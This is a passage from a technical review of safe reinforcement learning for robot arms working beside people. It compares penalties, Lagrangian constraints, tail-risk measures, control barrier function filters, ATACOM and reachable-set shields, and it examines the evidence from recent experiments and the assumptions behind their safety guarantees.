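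Experiments on robots give stronger evidence that penalties are hard to tune than that they give worse results. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, penalised a simulated robot each time a safety mechanism intervened. A penalty of 0.01 had no effect, while one of 0.1 made the robot avoid interventions but perform its task less well. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a humanoid to squat without dropping its body below 0.4 m. A well-chosen penalty was about as safe and effective as their constrained method, but the right size depended heavily on the task and they could not know it beforehand.

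### The constrained problem and its multiplier

The standard mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The process has states, actions, probabilities for what follows each action, a starting distribution and a time limit. It also has two separate scores for every step: a reward r and a safety cost c, which is never negative. The learner has to find the policy π that solves

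maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the expected total reward of an episode, J_C is its expected total cost, and d is the cap.

A common way to solve this uses the Lagrangian, which joins the two scores with a multiplier λ:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

For a given λ, the policy learns from the reward minus λ times the cost, just as it would with a penalty. The difference is that λ changes during training. After each round of practice, the algorithm measures the average cost and sets

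λ ← λ + η × (J_C − d), but never below 0

where η controls how fast λ moves. For example, suppose the bench arm can vary its path gradually, the cap is three near misses an hour, η is 0.5, and λ starts at zero:

| Round | λ during practice | Near misses an hour | Excess over the cap | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7 | +4 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 6 | +3 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4 | +1 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 1 | −2 | 3.0 |
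| 5 | 3.0 | 2 | −1 | 2.5 |

In the first round, near misses carry no penalty, and the arm does nothing to avoid them. The multiplier that sets the penalty then rises while the arm exceeds the cap on near misses and falls when the arm stays below it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, therefore describes the multiplier as a learned price.

The penalty weight λ reacts late: in round 3 it is still rising although near misses are already falling, and the arm becomes too cautious in round 4. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this delay can trap training in a cycle of unsafe and overcautious policies. With the three fixed paths above, the cycle would never end, because a weight below 4 selects the fast path and a weight above 4 selects the slow one. The arm could meet the cap on average by taking the fast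 path 60% of the time, but it would still have five near misses in every hour it spent on that path.

Several methods damp these swings. The basic update responds only to the accumulated excess, so Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) added terms for the current excess and its rate of change. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates disturbances in the constrained quantity and compensates for them, but the evidence for it comes only from simulation. Other methods learn a separate penalty weight for each state, which could be high beside the worker's hands and low over the bin. But a network that learns these penalty weights can set them too high for safe states near a hazard, or lose the correct one for a state that is still dangerous as the policy changes.

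### What an average allows

A cap on expected cost limits the average over many episodes, so a robot can meet it despite causing a severe impact once in a thousand episodes. Suppose the cost is the impact energy in excess of the 0.49 J limit for a hand, and the cap is an average of 0.01 J per trip. At 2 m/s the bench arm delivers 8.52 J to a clamped hand, an excess of 8.03 J. If that happens once in 1,000 trips, or about once a shift, the average excess is 0.008 J and the arm meets the cap.

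An arm that exceeded the limit by 0.008 J on every trip would have the same average cost, though nobody would notice the difference between its touch and a permitted one. The multiplier responds only to the average, so it changes in the same way for both arms.

One remedy is to cap the average cost of the worst episodes, a measure known as conditional value at risk. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses the worst 10% of episodes. For the arm with one severe impact in 1,000 trips, this average is 0.08 J, which is ten times the overall average and well above the cap.

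Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on simulated robots that had to reach targets among hazards. The cost limit was 25 units per episode of up to 1,000 steps. In the worst tenth of episodes, the average cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of the policies also exceeded the limit on average across all episodes, so the results mainly show that training failed to meet even the ordinary limit. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which restricts each change to the policy so that its predicted cost stays within the limit, gave the clearest example of a misleading average. On the simplest task, its cost averaged 19 overall but 139 in the worst tenth of episodes. It also earned about a ninth of the reward of the best policies.

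Stricter training did not help on that task. The two researchers tried four kinds of stronger constraint, including some aimed directly at the worst episodes, and the robots stopped earning reward before those episodes came within budget. With simulated running robots that had a speed limit, several methods kept the worst episodes within budget without giving up reward. The bench arm is probably more like the robots that failed, because it has to deliver the part to the worker's hands.

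The worst episodes also have to occur before they can be measured, and the 100 episodes that Tetteh and Fleming ran for each policy would usually miss an impact that happens once in 1,000 trips. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) instead uses extreme value theory, which estimates rare, severe losses from the pattern of milder ones. This could work for the bench arm if severe impacts were harder versions of light ones, but it would miss a severe impact with a different cause, such as a worker falling across the bench.

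Developers can also cap the probability that anything unsafe happens during a trip. If the expected number of unsafe steps per trip is at most 0.001, the chance of any unsafe step is also at most 0.001. The reverse does not hold, because a policy that takes 20 unsafe steps in one trip out of 1,000 has a 0.001 chance of an unsafe trip but an expected 0.02 unsafe steps per trip. Mestres and colleagues found that training on the probability directly tended to stall, possibly because it gave the learner too little information, so they capped expected cost in their experiments.

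*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a stricter constraint, under which the total cost of an episode must stay within a cap with probability 1. This rules out even rare trips with a severe impact, if a single such impact would exceed the cap. But no number of practice trips can establish that the probability is exactly 1.

### Moving the violations into simulation

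A robot that learns from penalties or constraints usually has to behave unsafely in order to learn. A collision penalty cannot prevent the first collision, and a multiplier that starts at zero rises only after the policy has exceeded the cap. In Thumm and Althoff's *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022), a simulated person blocked an arm's best path to its goal. Without a safety mechanism, the arm hit the person in almost every episode in the first half of training and in about a quarter of episodes in the second half.

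Simulation lets the robot make those mistakes without hurting anyone, and it can provide far more practice than a real arm could. The remaining danger comes from differences between the simulation and the workplace. To make their policies less sensitive to these differences, Mestres and colleagues randomly varied friction, disturbances and sensor errors during training. They then ran the policies on a real humanoid and a real drone without further training.

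Human behavior is harder to vary realistically in simulation. The simulated person in Thumm and colleagues' 2023 study replayed recorded movements from random starting positions, so could not flinch or push back. Gu and colleagues discuss mixed reality as an alternative, where a real person wearing a headset works with a virtual robot. This would capture real reactions without the risk of the robot hitting anyone, but headsets are inconvenient and can cause motion sickness and fatigue.

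An early attempt to train a robot to follow the industrial safety standard shows how much can change outside the simulator. In *Safety-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Cobots* (Abbas, Mehak and colleagues, 2024), a UR5 arm learned to grasp a cube. The reward included a penalty of 0.5 for colliding at more than 0.25 m/s, a figure the team took from ISO 10218. The team trained one policy with the safety penalties and one without, and then moved both to a real arm in a cell with safety sensors. The table shows averages per attempt for the task without an obstacle, except for the collision speed and force:

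| Measure | Without safety penalties | With safety penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Speed during collision, simulation | 0.439 m/s | 0.231 m/s |
| Collisions, real arm | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Speed violations, real arm | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| Force during collision, real arm | 34.9 N | 37.1 N |
| Successful grasps, real arm | 15% | 25% |

The penalties nearly halved the collision speed in simulation, but on the real arm the safety-trained policy collided twice as often and broke the speed limit five times as often. With a bar in the way, it hit the bar and the surroundings less often, but it again broke the speed limit more often and produced higher forces. Abbas and colleagues suspect that the cause is how the simulator handles contact. With about 20 real attempts per policy, chance could explain some of the differences, but the results do not support relying on the trained speed limit.

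The team nevertheless concluded that both policies reached safety integrity level 2, a grade for how reliably a safety function works when needed. They calculated the failure probability by dividing the number of violations by the number of steps. But most steps place no demand on a safety function, so this method makes failures look much rarer than they were. The policy without safety penalties received the same grade, so the grade is not evidence that the penalties worked. The team left tests with moving people for future work.

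### ContactRL

A year later, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which the robot has to touch a person. In *ContactRL*, a UR3e arm picks a small object, such as a screw, from an open palm. The policy receives the gripper's position and velocity and the hand's position, and outputs a small movement in three dimensions. The team trained it in simulation with force measurements in the reward, using 50 N as the limit for comfortable contact.

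The reward has four parts. The first favours approaching the hand and pays 500 points on contact. The second depends on the contact force F, and the other two encourage smooth motion and smaller steps near the hand. With the weights the team chose, the first two parts together pay

500 + 2 × (50 − F)

for a contact. A touch at 10 N earns 580 points, one at 50 N earns 500, and one at 51 N earns 498. Nothing special happens at the limit, and the total stays positive up to 300 N, above the standard's 280 N limit for an impact on the hand. ContactRL therefore trains with a penalty in the sense used above, although its formula contains a force limit. It produces gentle contact because gentle contact earns more, and the limit itself does not rule anything out.

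The team removed some of the terms to show how much each contributed. With only the reward for reaching, 52% of simulated attempts exceeded 50 N. Adding the force term reduced this to 13%. Doubling the force term's weight made the arm too cautious, but combining the doubled weight with the two motion terms gave the fastest safe policy, with a violation rate of 0.2%.

Mulkana and colleagues then compared this policy with two constrained methods, CPO and a version of the soft actor-critic algorithm with a Lagrangian multiplier, over 1,000 simulated attempts:

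| Method | Success | Time | Mean force | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContactRL | 87.17% | 0.50 s | 9.90 N | 0.20% |
| CPO | 33.33% | 0.35 s | 6.09 N | 2.41% |
| Soft actor-critic with a multiplier | 55.60% | 1.08 s | 14.77 N | 0.20% |

The paper's summary gives the success rate as 87.7%. ContactRL and the multiplier method have the same violation rate, but ContactRL completes the task more often. This is a fair counterexample to the claim that constraints always work better, although the team tried five versions of its own reward and does not describe similar tuning for the other methods. The 0.2% violation rate is also based on very few events. The team counts one violation in 1,000 attempts, which would be 0.1% and is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. For the bench arm, a rate of 0.2% would mean about two violations per shift.

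In tests on a real arm, twelve people held five objects in two positions, three times each, for 360 handovers. Few learned policies have undergone this many contact trials with people. The normal force on the palm stayed below 10 N in every trial, well under 50 N, and below 7 N in 95% of trials. A cylinder and a screw produced the highest forces and a cube the lowest.

But a run-time filter limited the real arm's energy in every trial, so the trials cannot separate the effect of training from that of the filter. The participants were told to act cautiously, and some moved their hands to help the robot complete the pickup. In a separate accuracy test, only half the reaches ended within 1 cm of the target. The simulated hand was a flat 0.5 kg plate, and the task did not involve a hand trapped against a bench.

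### The case for learning safety

Emergency stops can keep people safe, but they delay work, and sudden braking can be uncomfortable for people nearby. According to *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), industrial collaborative robots typically follow only predefined safety rules and cannot adapt to live data about people. With a policy that anticipated the worker, a robot could take another route or fetch a different part first. In *Proactive Human Avoidance in Collaborative Logistics*, Marzi (2026) applies this idea to scheduling, using reinforcement learning to reduce the stops and slowdowns caused by people entering a shared zone.

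In 2023, Thumm and colleagues measured the possible benefit of replacing a robot's risky actions before they trigger a safety stop. They used a simulated arm that reached for targets near a person, with a safety mechanism that stopped the arm whenever a collision could no longer be ruled out. The mechanism intervened in 2.5% of steps, or ten times in a full 400-step attempt. Replacing risky actions reduced this to about 0.25% of steps, or once per attempt, with little or no loss in performance.

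That result shows the value of anticipation, but the improvement came from a program that checked and changed the policy's actions. The team also trained an arm with a multiplier to keep interventions below a cap. Even after extensive tuning, the arm failed to learn a policy that did the task well with fewer stops. Thumm and Althoff's 2022 experiment is better evidence for learning because their arm learned to go around the person who blocked its path, while a safety mechanism prevented dangerous collisions.

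There is also a strong case for learning when contact is the purpose of the task. A rule that stops the arm before every touch would make ContactRL's handover impossible. Some tasks also need a minimum force. In *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (2026), a humanoid learns to interact physically with a partner, and one part of its reward is meant to keep the contact force between 5 and 50 N. A reward can express such a range directly, and the robot can learn to stay within it through practice.

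### Learned safety as a guarantee

Mulkana and colleagues added the filter because, they write, their policy alone cannot guarantee safety when its actions include the randomness expected in the real world. With the filter, none of their 360 handovers produced a force above 10 N. This is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee safety on untested trips, because the true rate of such forces could still be up to about 0.8%, or eight a shift.

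Mestres and colleagues come closest to a mathematical guarantee. Their method changes the policy in the direction that most improves the reward, subject to a condition that keeps the expected cost within its cap. They prove that, with high probability, the expected cost during training exceeds the cap by at most an amount that depends on estimation errors and shrinks as the robot practises more between updates.

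The proof requires an enormous amount of practice. A small network might have 100,000 parameters, with each component of the estimated gradient between −1 and 1. For an error of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure per update, the formula then requires about 350 million episodes before every update. The team acknowledges that its experiments did not meet this condition, and that the policies were safer in practice than the proof could guarantee. Even if the condition held, the proof would cover only the cap on expected cost, and a policy can stay under that cap while still causing a rare severe impact.

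Meeting a cap in training also does not ensure that the policy meets it later. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data, and that penalties are no better. A worker who leans across the bench for the first time creates such new data. Continued learning makes the problem worse, because evidence about last week's policy may not apply to this week's. To show with 95% confidence that severe impacts occur less than once in a million trips, the bench arm would need about three million trips without one, or 3,125 shifts, all with the same policy.

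Researchers have responded by enforcing the limit outside the policy. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) lists reliable force sensing, suitable controllers and mechanisms that enforce hard limits at run time among the requirements for controlling contact force safely. In 2024, Abbas and colleagues put a limit from ISO 10218 into the reward. In 2026, Parma and colleagues instead enforced the standard's requirements with control barrier functions, which correct the robot's commands as it moves.

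## Control barrier functions

A safety filter is a component between the policy and the motors that checks each action the policy outputs. It passes on permitted actions and replaces unsafe ones with the nearest permitted action. Because the check doesn't use the reward, a fast swing towards a worker's elbow gets the same correction whether it came from exploration, a badly written reward or an unfamiliar situation. The filter needs the worker's position and a definition of which actions are permitted.

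A control barrier function defines the permitted actions. It is a function h of the state x, which can include the positions and speeds of both the robot and the person. (In this section h no longer means a person's speed, as it did in the formula for the separation distance.) The safe set consists of all states where h(x) is at least zero. To keep the robot inside it, the filter enforces

dh/dt ≥ −αh

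where α is a positive number. If h is large, it may fall quickly. As h approaches zero it has to fall more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there. The function qualifies as a control barrier function only if every state in the safe set leaves the robot at least one command that meets this condition.

At each control step, the filter searches for the command u that is closest to the policy's command:

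minimise ‖u − u_policy‖²

subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x) and the limits of the motors

Here f describes how the state changes without a command, g describes the effect of the command, and ∇h describes how h varies with the state, so the left side of the constraint is dh/dt. The optimisation problem is a quadratic program because it minimises a squared difference under constraints that are linear in u, and computers solve small quadratic programs quickly. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) used one program to protect five regions of an arm, and a laptop processor solved it within 2.2 ms in 99% of steps.

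### An arm approaching a hand

Suppose a hand rests on the bench, the arm's gripper is a distance d away, and the gripper should stay at least 10 cm from the hand. The simplest barrier function is

h = d − 0.1

If the gripper approaches at speed v, then h falls at the rate v, and the condition becomes

v ≤ α(d − 0.1)

With α = 2 per second, the gripper may approach at 2 m/s from 1.1 m away, at 1 m/s from 0.6 m and at 0.2 m/s from 0.2 m. If the policy keeps commanding 2 m/s, the filter does not change the command until the gripper is 1.1 m from the hand, and then lowers it continuously. From then on, the gap left before the minimum separation shrinks by 86% every second but never reaches zero. A larger α would let the arm keep its speed for longer and then slow down more sharply.

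This rule assumes that the arm can change its speed at will. At 2 m/s, the rule requires a deceleration of α × v, or 4 m/s², but the bench arm can decelerate at only 2.33 m/s² and needs 1.06 m to stop. If it starts to slow down 1.1 m from the hand, it stops about 4 cm away, inside the 10 cm margin.

One remedy is to include the stopping distance in the barrier function:

h = d − 0.1 − vt − v²/(2a)

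where t is the reaction time and a the braking deceleration. Speed is now part of the state, so the filter has to control acceleration instead of setting the speed directly.

If the hand approaches at speed w, the simple rule becomes v ≤ α(d − 0.1) − w. For a hand approaching at 1.6 m/s, the permitted speed is zero at 0.9 m from the hand and negative at shorter distances, so the arm has to back away. At 0.6 m it should be retreating at 0.6 m/s. An arm still advancing at 1 m/s would need about 0.7 s to reverse to that speed, and the hand covers 1.1 m in that time. The barrier function therefore has to include the distance the person travels while the arm stops, as the separation formula does.

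The table shows the highest speed at which the arm remains in the safe set, up to the 2 m/s that the policy commands:

| Gap beyond the 10 cm margin | Simple rule, still hand | With reaction and braking, still hand | With reaction and braking, hand approaching at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 2.00 m/s | 2.00 m/s | 1.62 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 2.00 m/s | 1.94 m/s | 0.86 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 1.00 m/s | 1.31 m/s | 0.39 m/s |
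| 0.25 m | 0.50 m/s | 0.87 m/s | 0.11 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 0.20 m/s | 0.49 m/s | 0 |

The simple rule is stricter than necessary near a still hand and too lenient further away, where the arm moves fast and needs the most room to stop.

Barrier functions can represent contact limits too. With h = 0.49 − ½ × 4.26 × v², the safe set contains every speed up to 0.48 m/s, the bench arm's limit for a clamped hand.

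### Building in the ISO 10218 rule

In June 2026, Parma and colleagues built the standard's separation rule into a barrier function. Their filter predicts how the distance between the robot and the person would develop if the robot reacted and braked now, and finds the smallest distance during that stop, d_min. The barrier function is

h = d_min − C

where C is a margin of 0.25 m. Instead of a constant approach speed, the prediction uses the person's measured speed and acceleration, and assumes that the acceleration stays constant while the robot stops. Someone who is slowing down or walking away therefore restricts the robot much less.

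The team tested the idea on a ceiling-mounted UR10e arm doing a pick-and-place task. A camera tracked 18 points on the person's body, and a radar sensor checked the person's position. They compared two controllers that used the barrier function with a baseline that did not. Method I followed the planned motion as closely as the barrier allowed, but could swerve as far as necessary. Method II could also slow down along the path, but could stray only a limited distance from it. The baseline stayed on the path and reduced its speed according to the standard formula, with a person approaching at 1.6 m/s.

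All three controllers ran for 15,000 seconds in simulation with the same recording of human movement:

| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached | Average share of planned pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41 | 100% | 15% |
| Method I, free to swerve | 994 | 62.91% | Not applicable |
| Method II, slows and stays near its path | 789 | 92.91% | 81% |

Method I completed the most laps but missed more than a third of its waypoints and swerved into the operator's space. In simulation, Method II's mean trajectory error was 63% lower, at 1.4 cm instead of 3.8 cm. On the real arm, it was 51% lower, at 1.1 cm instead of 2.3 cm. These percentages measure how much better the arm kept to its path, not how much safer the person was.

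The gain over the baseline is large, but its exact size is unclear. Method II completed 19 times as many laps, yet its average speed was 5.4 times as high, and the two ratios should be about equal for robots that follow the same path. The recorded person also couldn't react to the robot, whereas a worker who was present might step back from an arm that kept moving.

Parma and colleagues' test on the real arm shows the limits of their conclusion that the framework mathematically guarantees safety. When the person moved quickly towards the robot, h sometimes became negative while the arm was still approaching. The arm then braked and often reversed, but it couldn't do so immediately. A negative h means that the predicted distance was under 0.25 m, which breaches the margin but isn't necessarily a collision.

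The margin would be less adequate if a worker stumbled from a standstill, again accelerating at 3 m/s². With the team's reaction time of 0.15 s and braking of 2.5 m/s², an arm moving at 1 m/s needs 0.55 s to stop. The worker would cover 0.45 m in that time, almost twice the margin. The filter updates its prediction 500 times a second, so it would respond early in the fall, but the braking limit would stay the same. The team suggests increasing C to allow for such errors, though this would lose some of the time saved.

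### Barriers learned from people

Workers who teach robots by demonstration usually lack the engineering knowledge to write a barrier function for distance. *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with SECURE, which learns the barrier function from examples. SECURE was an early attempt to combine barrier-function filters with inverse reinforcement learning.

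The teacher provides safe states, taken from demonstrations of the task, and "near-dangerous" states, which the robot would have to pass through before causing harm. Nobody has to demonstrate a collision. A neural network learns an h that is positive for the safe states and negative for the near-dangerous ones. When the robot runs, instead of solving the quadratic program, the filter draws a batch of possible actions from the policy, discards those that would make h fall too fast, and averages the rest. If the average fails the same test, the filter uses the permitted action closest to it. If too few actions pass, it samples more widely.

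In a simulation with 16 other moving cars, the filter reduced the share of dangerous runs from 75.4% to 4.2% without lowering the success rate. The researchers also tested a real robot arm that cut tofu while a person's arm was in the way. All ten runs of each unfiltered policy were dangerous, and none of the ten filtered runs was. The reported 12.5% improvement in task completion means nine successful runs instead of eight.

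Twelve people who were not roboticists then taught a robot arm to serve coffee. They guided it by hand through five demonstrations. The researchers replayed these and paused the robot at four points, where each participant moved their own arm around the robot to show which positions felt safe or unsafe. Participants also tilted the gripper to show how far the cup could lean before coffee might spill. Each person's session took less than an hour.

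In a second session, the participants reached for a book and turned to certain pages while the robot put down the coffee. Each rated twelve runs covering four combinations of training data. Scores were highest when the policy had learned from everyone's demonstrations and the barrier only from the participant's own. That combination averaged 35.4 out of 42 for safety and 36.4 for perceived safety, against 31.3 and 33.2 for the lowest-rated one, but the differences were not statistically significant. With a barrier learned from the whole group, one participant felt that the robot was "aiming the coffee cup to my face".

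The paper presents the study as evidence that users can teach a robot to avoid people and not spill coffee. The ratings support this only weakly, because the team reported no counts of collisions or spills and included no runs without the filter. The tofu experiment is better evidence that the filter prevents contact, although the researchers taught the robot themselves.

Later work needs less from the teacher. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns a barrier function from recordings of an expert's positions, without actions or safety labels. The method treats the expert's states as safe and the learner's as unsafe. This labeling is crude because many of the learner's states are harmless, but it worked on a small wheeled robot. Two algorithms with the barrier never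 hit an obstacle in 20 trials each, while the same algorithms without it collided in 10 and 6 trials. With the barrier, one algorithm reached its goal 13 times, but the other did so only once, so it avoided collisions partly by making little progress. The trials used only stationary obstacles, none of them people.

### Filters on large pretrained policies

Developers can add a barrier function filter to a trained policy without retraining it, which makes these filters attractive for vision-language-action models. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes several combinations of the two, and *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) lists related filters for humanoids, including one that corrects a remote operator's commands.

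Agarwal's filter shows how well a control barrier function works when the hazard moves. A vision-language model names the object to avoid, a depth camera measures it, and the filter keeps the gripper, wrist and forearm outside an ellipsoid drawn around it. In simulation, the share of runs in which the robot disturbed the object fell from 65.62% to 27.27%, while task success fell only slightly, from 62.93% to 61.38%. The share of runs in which the robot touched the object fell from 53.85% to 13.17%. In tests on a real arm, the arm made contact in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

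This is a substantial reduction, but a worker could not rely on a filter that still allows contact in about one run in eight. Perception errors explain some of the remaining failures. In the condition where the object moved furthest, perfect knowledge of its shape and motion would have lowered the disturbance rate from 22.44% to 18.43%. In six of 624 runs, the model identified the wrong object, so the filter protected that one instead.

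The filter can also leave the robot stuck. Agarwal's policy sends ten actions at a time and receives no information about the filter's corrections until the next batch. With stationary hazards, the share of runs that avoided the hazard but failed the task rose from 1.5% to 21.94% when a filter covered the whole forearm.

### Confining actions to a constraint surface

ATACOM ("acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold") changes what the policy's output means instead of correcting it afterwards. *Robot reinforcement learning* (Robohub, 2021), an article by ATACOM's developers, explains the method with the analogy of a point on a sphere. If the point's velocity is always tangent to the sphere, the point never leaves the surface.

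A rule such as "stay at least 10 cm away" defines a region, so the method first turns it into a surface by adding a slack variable μ, which measures the room left before the limit. For the arm and the hand,

0.1 − d + μ = 0

Every pair of d and μ that satisfies this equation, with μ at least zero, lies on the surface. The policy's action selects a direction along the surface. Other terms compensate for motion that the robot doesn't control and pull the state back if it drifts off the surface. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) let μ change only at a rate that shrinks to zero as μ does. If that rate is linear in μ and commands are bounded, the arm's approach speed is again at most proportional to the remaining gap, so ATACOM and a barrier filter can impose much the same limit.

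Unlike a control barrier function filter, ATACOM doesn't solve an optimisation problem at each step, and the policy learns with actions that already respect the limit. Both methods need a model of the robot and a known constraint. Liu and colleagues also show that the number of limits the robot reaches at once can't exceed the number of independent commands, and that bounded disturbances can still cause bounded violations of the limits.

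Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested the method beside a person in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*. They first trained a simulated robot to deliver a cup, using a recording of a person moving around the same table, and it had about nine collisions in two million training steps. They then ran 25 trials with a real robot and a person who looked at a phone and ignored the robot while reaching for an object. There were no collisions, the minimum distance averaged 18.5 cm, and the robot delivered the cup without a spill in 96% of trials.

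Even with no collisions in 25 trials, the true collision rate could be as high as about 11%. The robot also depended on motion capture, a laboratory system that tracks people very precisely, and the team states that the method needs perfect perception to ensure safety. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) applies ATACOM to vision-language-action models, using spheres to cover the critical parts of the robot.

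### Where the guarantee fails

The proof that a robot stays in the safe set assumes that the barrier function is correct, measurements are exact, a permitted command exists at every moment, and control is continuous, but real filters do not fully meet any of these assumptions.

A learned barrier can label unsafe states as safe, and the filter then permits motion into them. When Yang and colleagues checked theirs on a simple problem with a known answer, the network mislabelled 4.1% of unsafe states in this way. In the simulation with cars, when the training data contained four safe states for every unsafe one, the network labelled every unsafe state as safe and the collision rate rose to 73.7%. A worker would probably produce such an imbalance without noticing, since ordinary demonstrations supply plenty of safe states and unsafe ones take extra effort to collect. Yang and colleagues also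 report few collisions after reversing half the labels. If the reversals were random, the labels carried no information, so this result is a reason to doubt the test rather than to trust the barrier. The paper claims empirical assurance, not an absolute guarantee.

The quadratic program can also have no solution, for example when a hand approaches faster than the arm can retreat. The controller then needs a fallback rule, which the barrier function does not provide. Parma and colleagues' controller brakes as hard as it can. If the computation takes too long, it instead repeats its previous command. Such delays occurred in 0.0004% of steps, about once every eight minutes, and a single repetition lasts only 2 ms. Agarwal's software runs the policy's original action when there is no solution, which leaves the robot unprotected when the conflict is greatest. That may be tolerable for a bottle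 on a table, but an arm beside a person needs a fallback that stops it.

Discrete control steps also weaken the safety guarantee, because the robot can't correct its command between updates. *Can I join you?* (2026) applies barrier functions to a group of humanoid robots. Its controller holds each command until the next update, so the paper describes the filter as a safety intervention, not a guarantee against collisions. The error grows with α. If α is 10 per second and the gripper is 10 cm from its limit, the rule lets it approach at 1 m/s. With five updates a second, the gripper moves 20 cm before the next correction and overshoots the limit by 10 cm.

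A moving hand makes slow updates more dangerous still:

| Filter | Time between updates | Distance a hand covers at 1.6 m/s | If no permitted command exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parma and colleagues | 0.002 s | 3 mm | Brakes as hard as possible |
| Yang and colleagues | 0.2 s | 32 cm | Keeps sampling actions |
| Agarwal | 0.25 s | 40 cm | Runs the policy's original action |

The first row is a best case because cameras usually update positions less often than the controller runs. Agarwal's moving hazards travelled at only 5 cm/s in simulation, so they covered just over 1 cm between updates. The filter's program has no term for the hazard's speed, and Agarwal lists adding one among the changes that would allow stronger guarantees.

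Faster updates shrink these violations but do not stop a robot from moving into a position it cannot escape. Robohub gives the example of prey that avoids each predator at every step but still ends up surrounded. At the bench, the arm could back away from the worker's left hand until a shelf blocks it, just as the right hand arrives. The arm can then only stop, and it needs enough time to do so before the right hand reaches it. Before each motion begins, reachable-set filters check that the robot could still stop in time wherever the person might move.

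## Checking each motion against where a person could be

A shield is a safety filter that checks planned motion against reachable sets. A reachable set contains every position that a person or robot could occupy within a given time under stated assumptions. The shield lets an arm start a motion only if the arm could then brake to a stop before anyone could touch it. The check does not consider what a person is likely to do, so it protects a worker who has sat still all morning as much as one who is about to reach across the bench.

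### Where the person and the arm could be

The shield calculates where a person's hand could be after a given time. It starts from the hand's measured position and adds the largest possible measurement error and the distance the hand could cover at its maximum speed, allowing for the sensor's delay. The region the robot arm could occupy is much narrower because the arm follows a planned path. The shield encloses each body part and each link of the robot in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, because a computer can quickly check whether two capsules overlap.

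Suppose the bench arm is moving at 1 m/s straight towards a worker's hand and begins an emergency stop. The hand can approach at up to 1.6 m/s. Ignoring measurement error and the size of the hand and gripper, the regions develop as follows:

| Time from now | Arm's travel | Hand's possible travel | Gap left from 1.3 m | Gap left from 1.0 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.10 m | 0.16 m | 1.04 m | 0.74 m |
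| 0.2 s | 0.19 m | 0.32 m | 0.79 m | 0.49 m |
| 0.3 s | 0.25 m | 0.48 m | 0.57 m | 0.27 m |
| 0.4 s | 0.30 m | 0.64 m | 0.36 m | 0.06 m |
| 0.53 s (arm at rest) | 0.31 m | 0.85 m | 0.14 m | Overlap |

At a starting distance of 1.3 m, the arm stops 14 cm short of the nearest point the hand could reach. At 1.0 m, the arm's region overlaps the hand's before the arm stops, so the arm should have started braking earlier.

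For a head-on approach, the check requires the same 1.16 m as the protective separation distance. In other directions, the shield can let the arm pass closer to a person because it follows the arm's actual path. At 2 m/s, the arm needs 0.96 s to react and stop, and a hand can cover 1.53 m in that time. If the arm's path stays at least 1.6 m from the worker's hand, the shield allows the motion at full speed. A fixed stopping distance for that speed would be 2.60 m.

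### One control step

The shield in Thumm and Althoff's *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* runs every 4 ms, while the policy outputs a new target for the joints every 200 ms. Each step proceeds in this order:

1. A planner turns the policy's latest target into an intended motion with gentle acceleration.
2. The shield takes the next 4 ms of that motion and appends a braking manoeuvre that brings the arm to a complete stop.
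3. It computes the regions that the arm and the person could occupy in each interval until the stop.
4. If no regions overlap, the arm executes the 4 ms of intended motion, and the new braking manoeuvre becomes the fallback.
5. If any regions overlap, the arm executes the last braking manoeuvre that passed.

The arm brakes along the path it was already following, and may do so at up to five times its normal acceleration limit. The shield repeats the check at every step, and the arm resumes its intended motion as soon as a check passes, often before it has stopped. Each check took 0.5 ms on average on a laptop.

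Frequent checks allow the arm to work closer to people. If the shield checked only once per action, the arm would move for 200 ms before it could brake. At 2 m/s, it would travel 40 cm in that time and a person's hand could travel 32 cm, which would add 72 cm to the required gap. Checking every 4 ms reduces that addition to about 1.4 cm.

### The proof and its assumptions

The safety proof uses induction to show that the arm always has a verified braking manoeuvre available from its present state. It first shows that the arm has one at the start, then that every step preserves this property.

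This is true at the start because the arm is at rest. If it is true at one step, it is also true at the next. If the next check passes, the arm moves for 4 ms during which contact is impossible, and it arrives exactly where the new braking manoeuvre begins. If the check fails, the arm executes the first 4 ms of the old manoeuvre, and the rest is still available. This is therefore true at every step.

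The old manoeuvre stays valid even though the person has since moved, because the shield checked it against every movement the person could make until the arm stopped.

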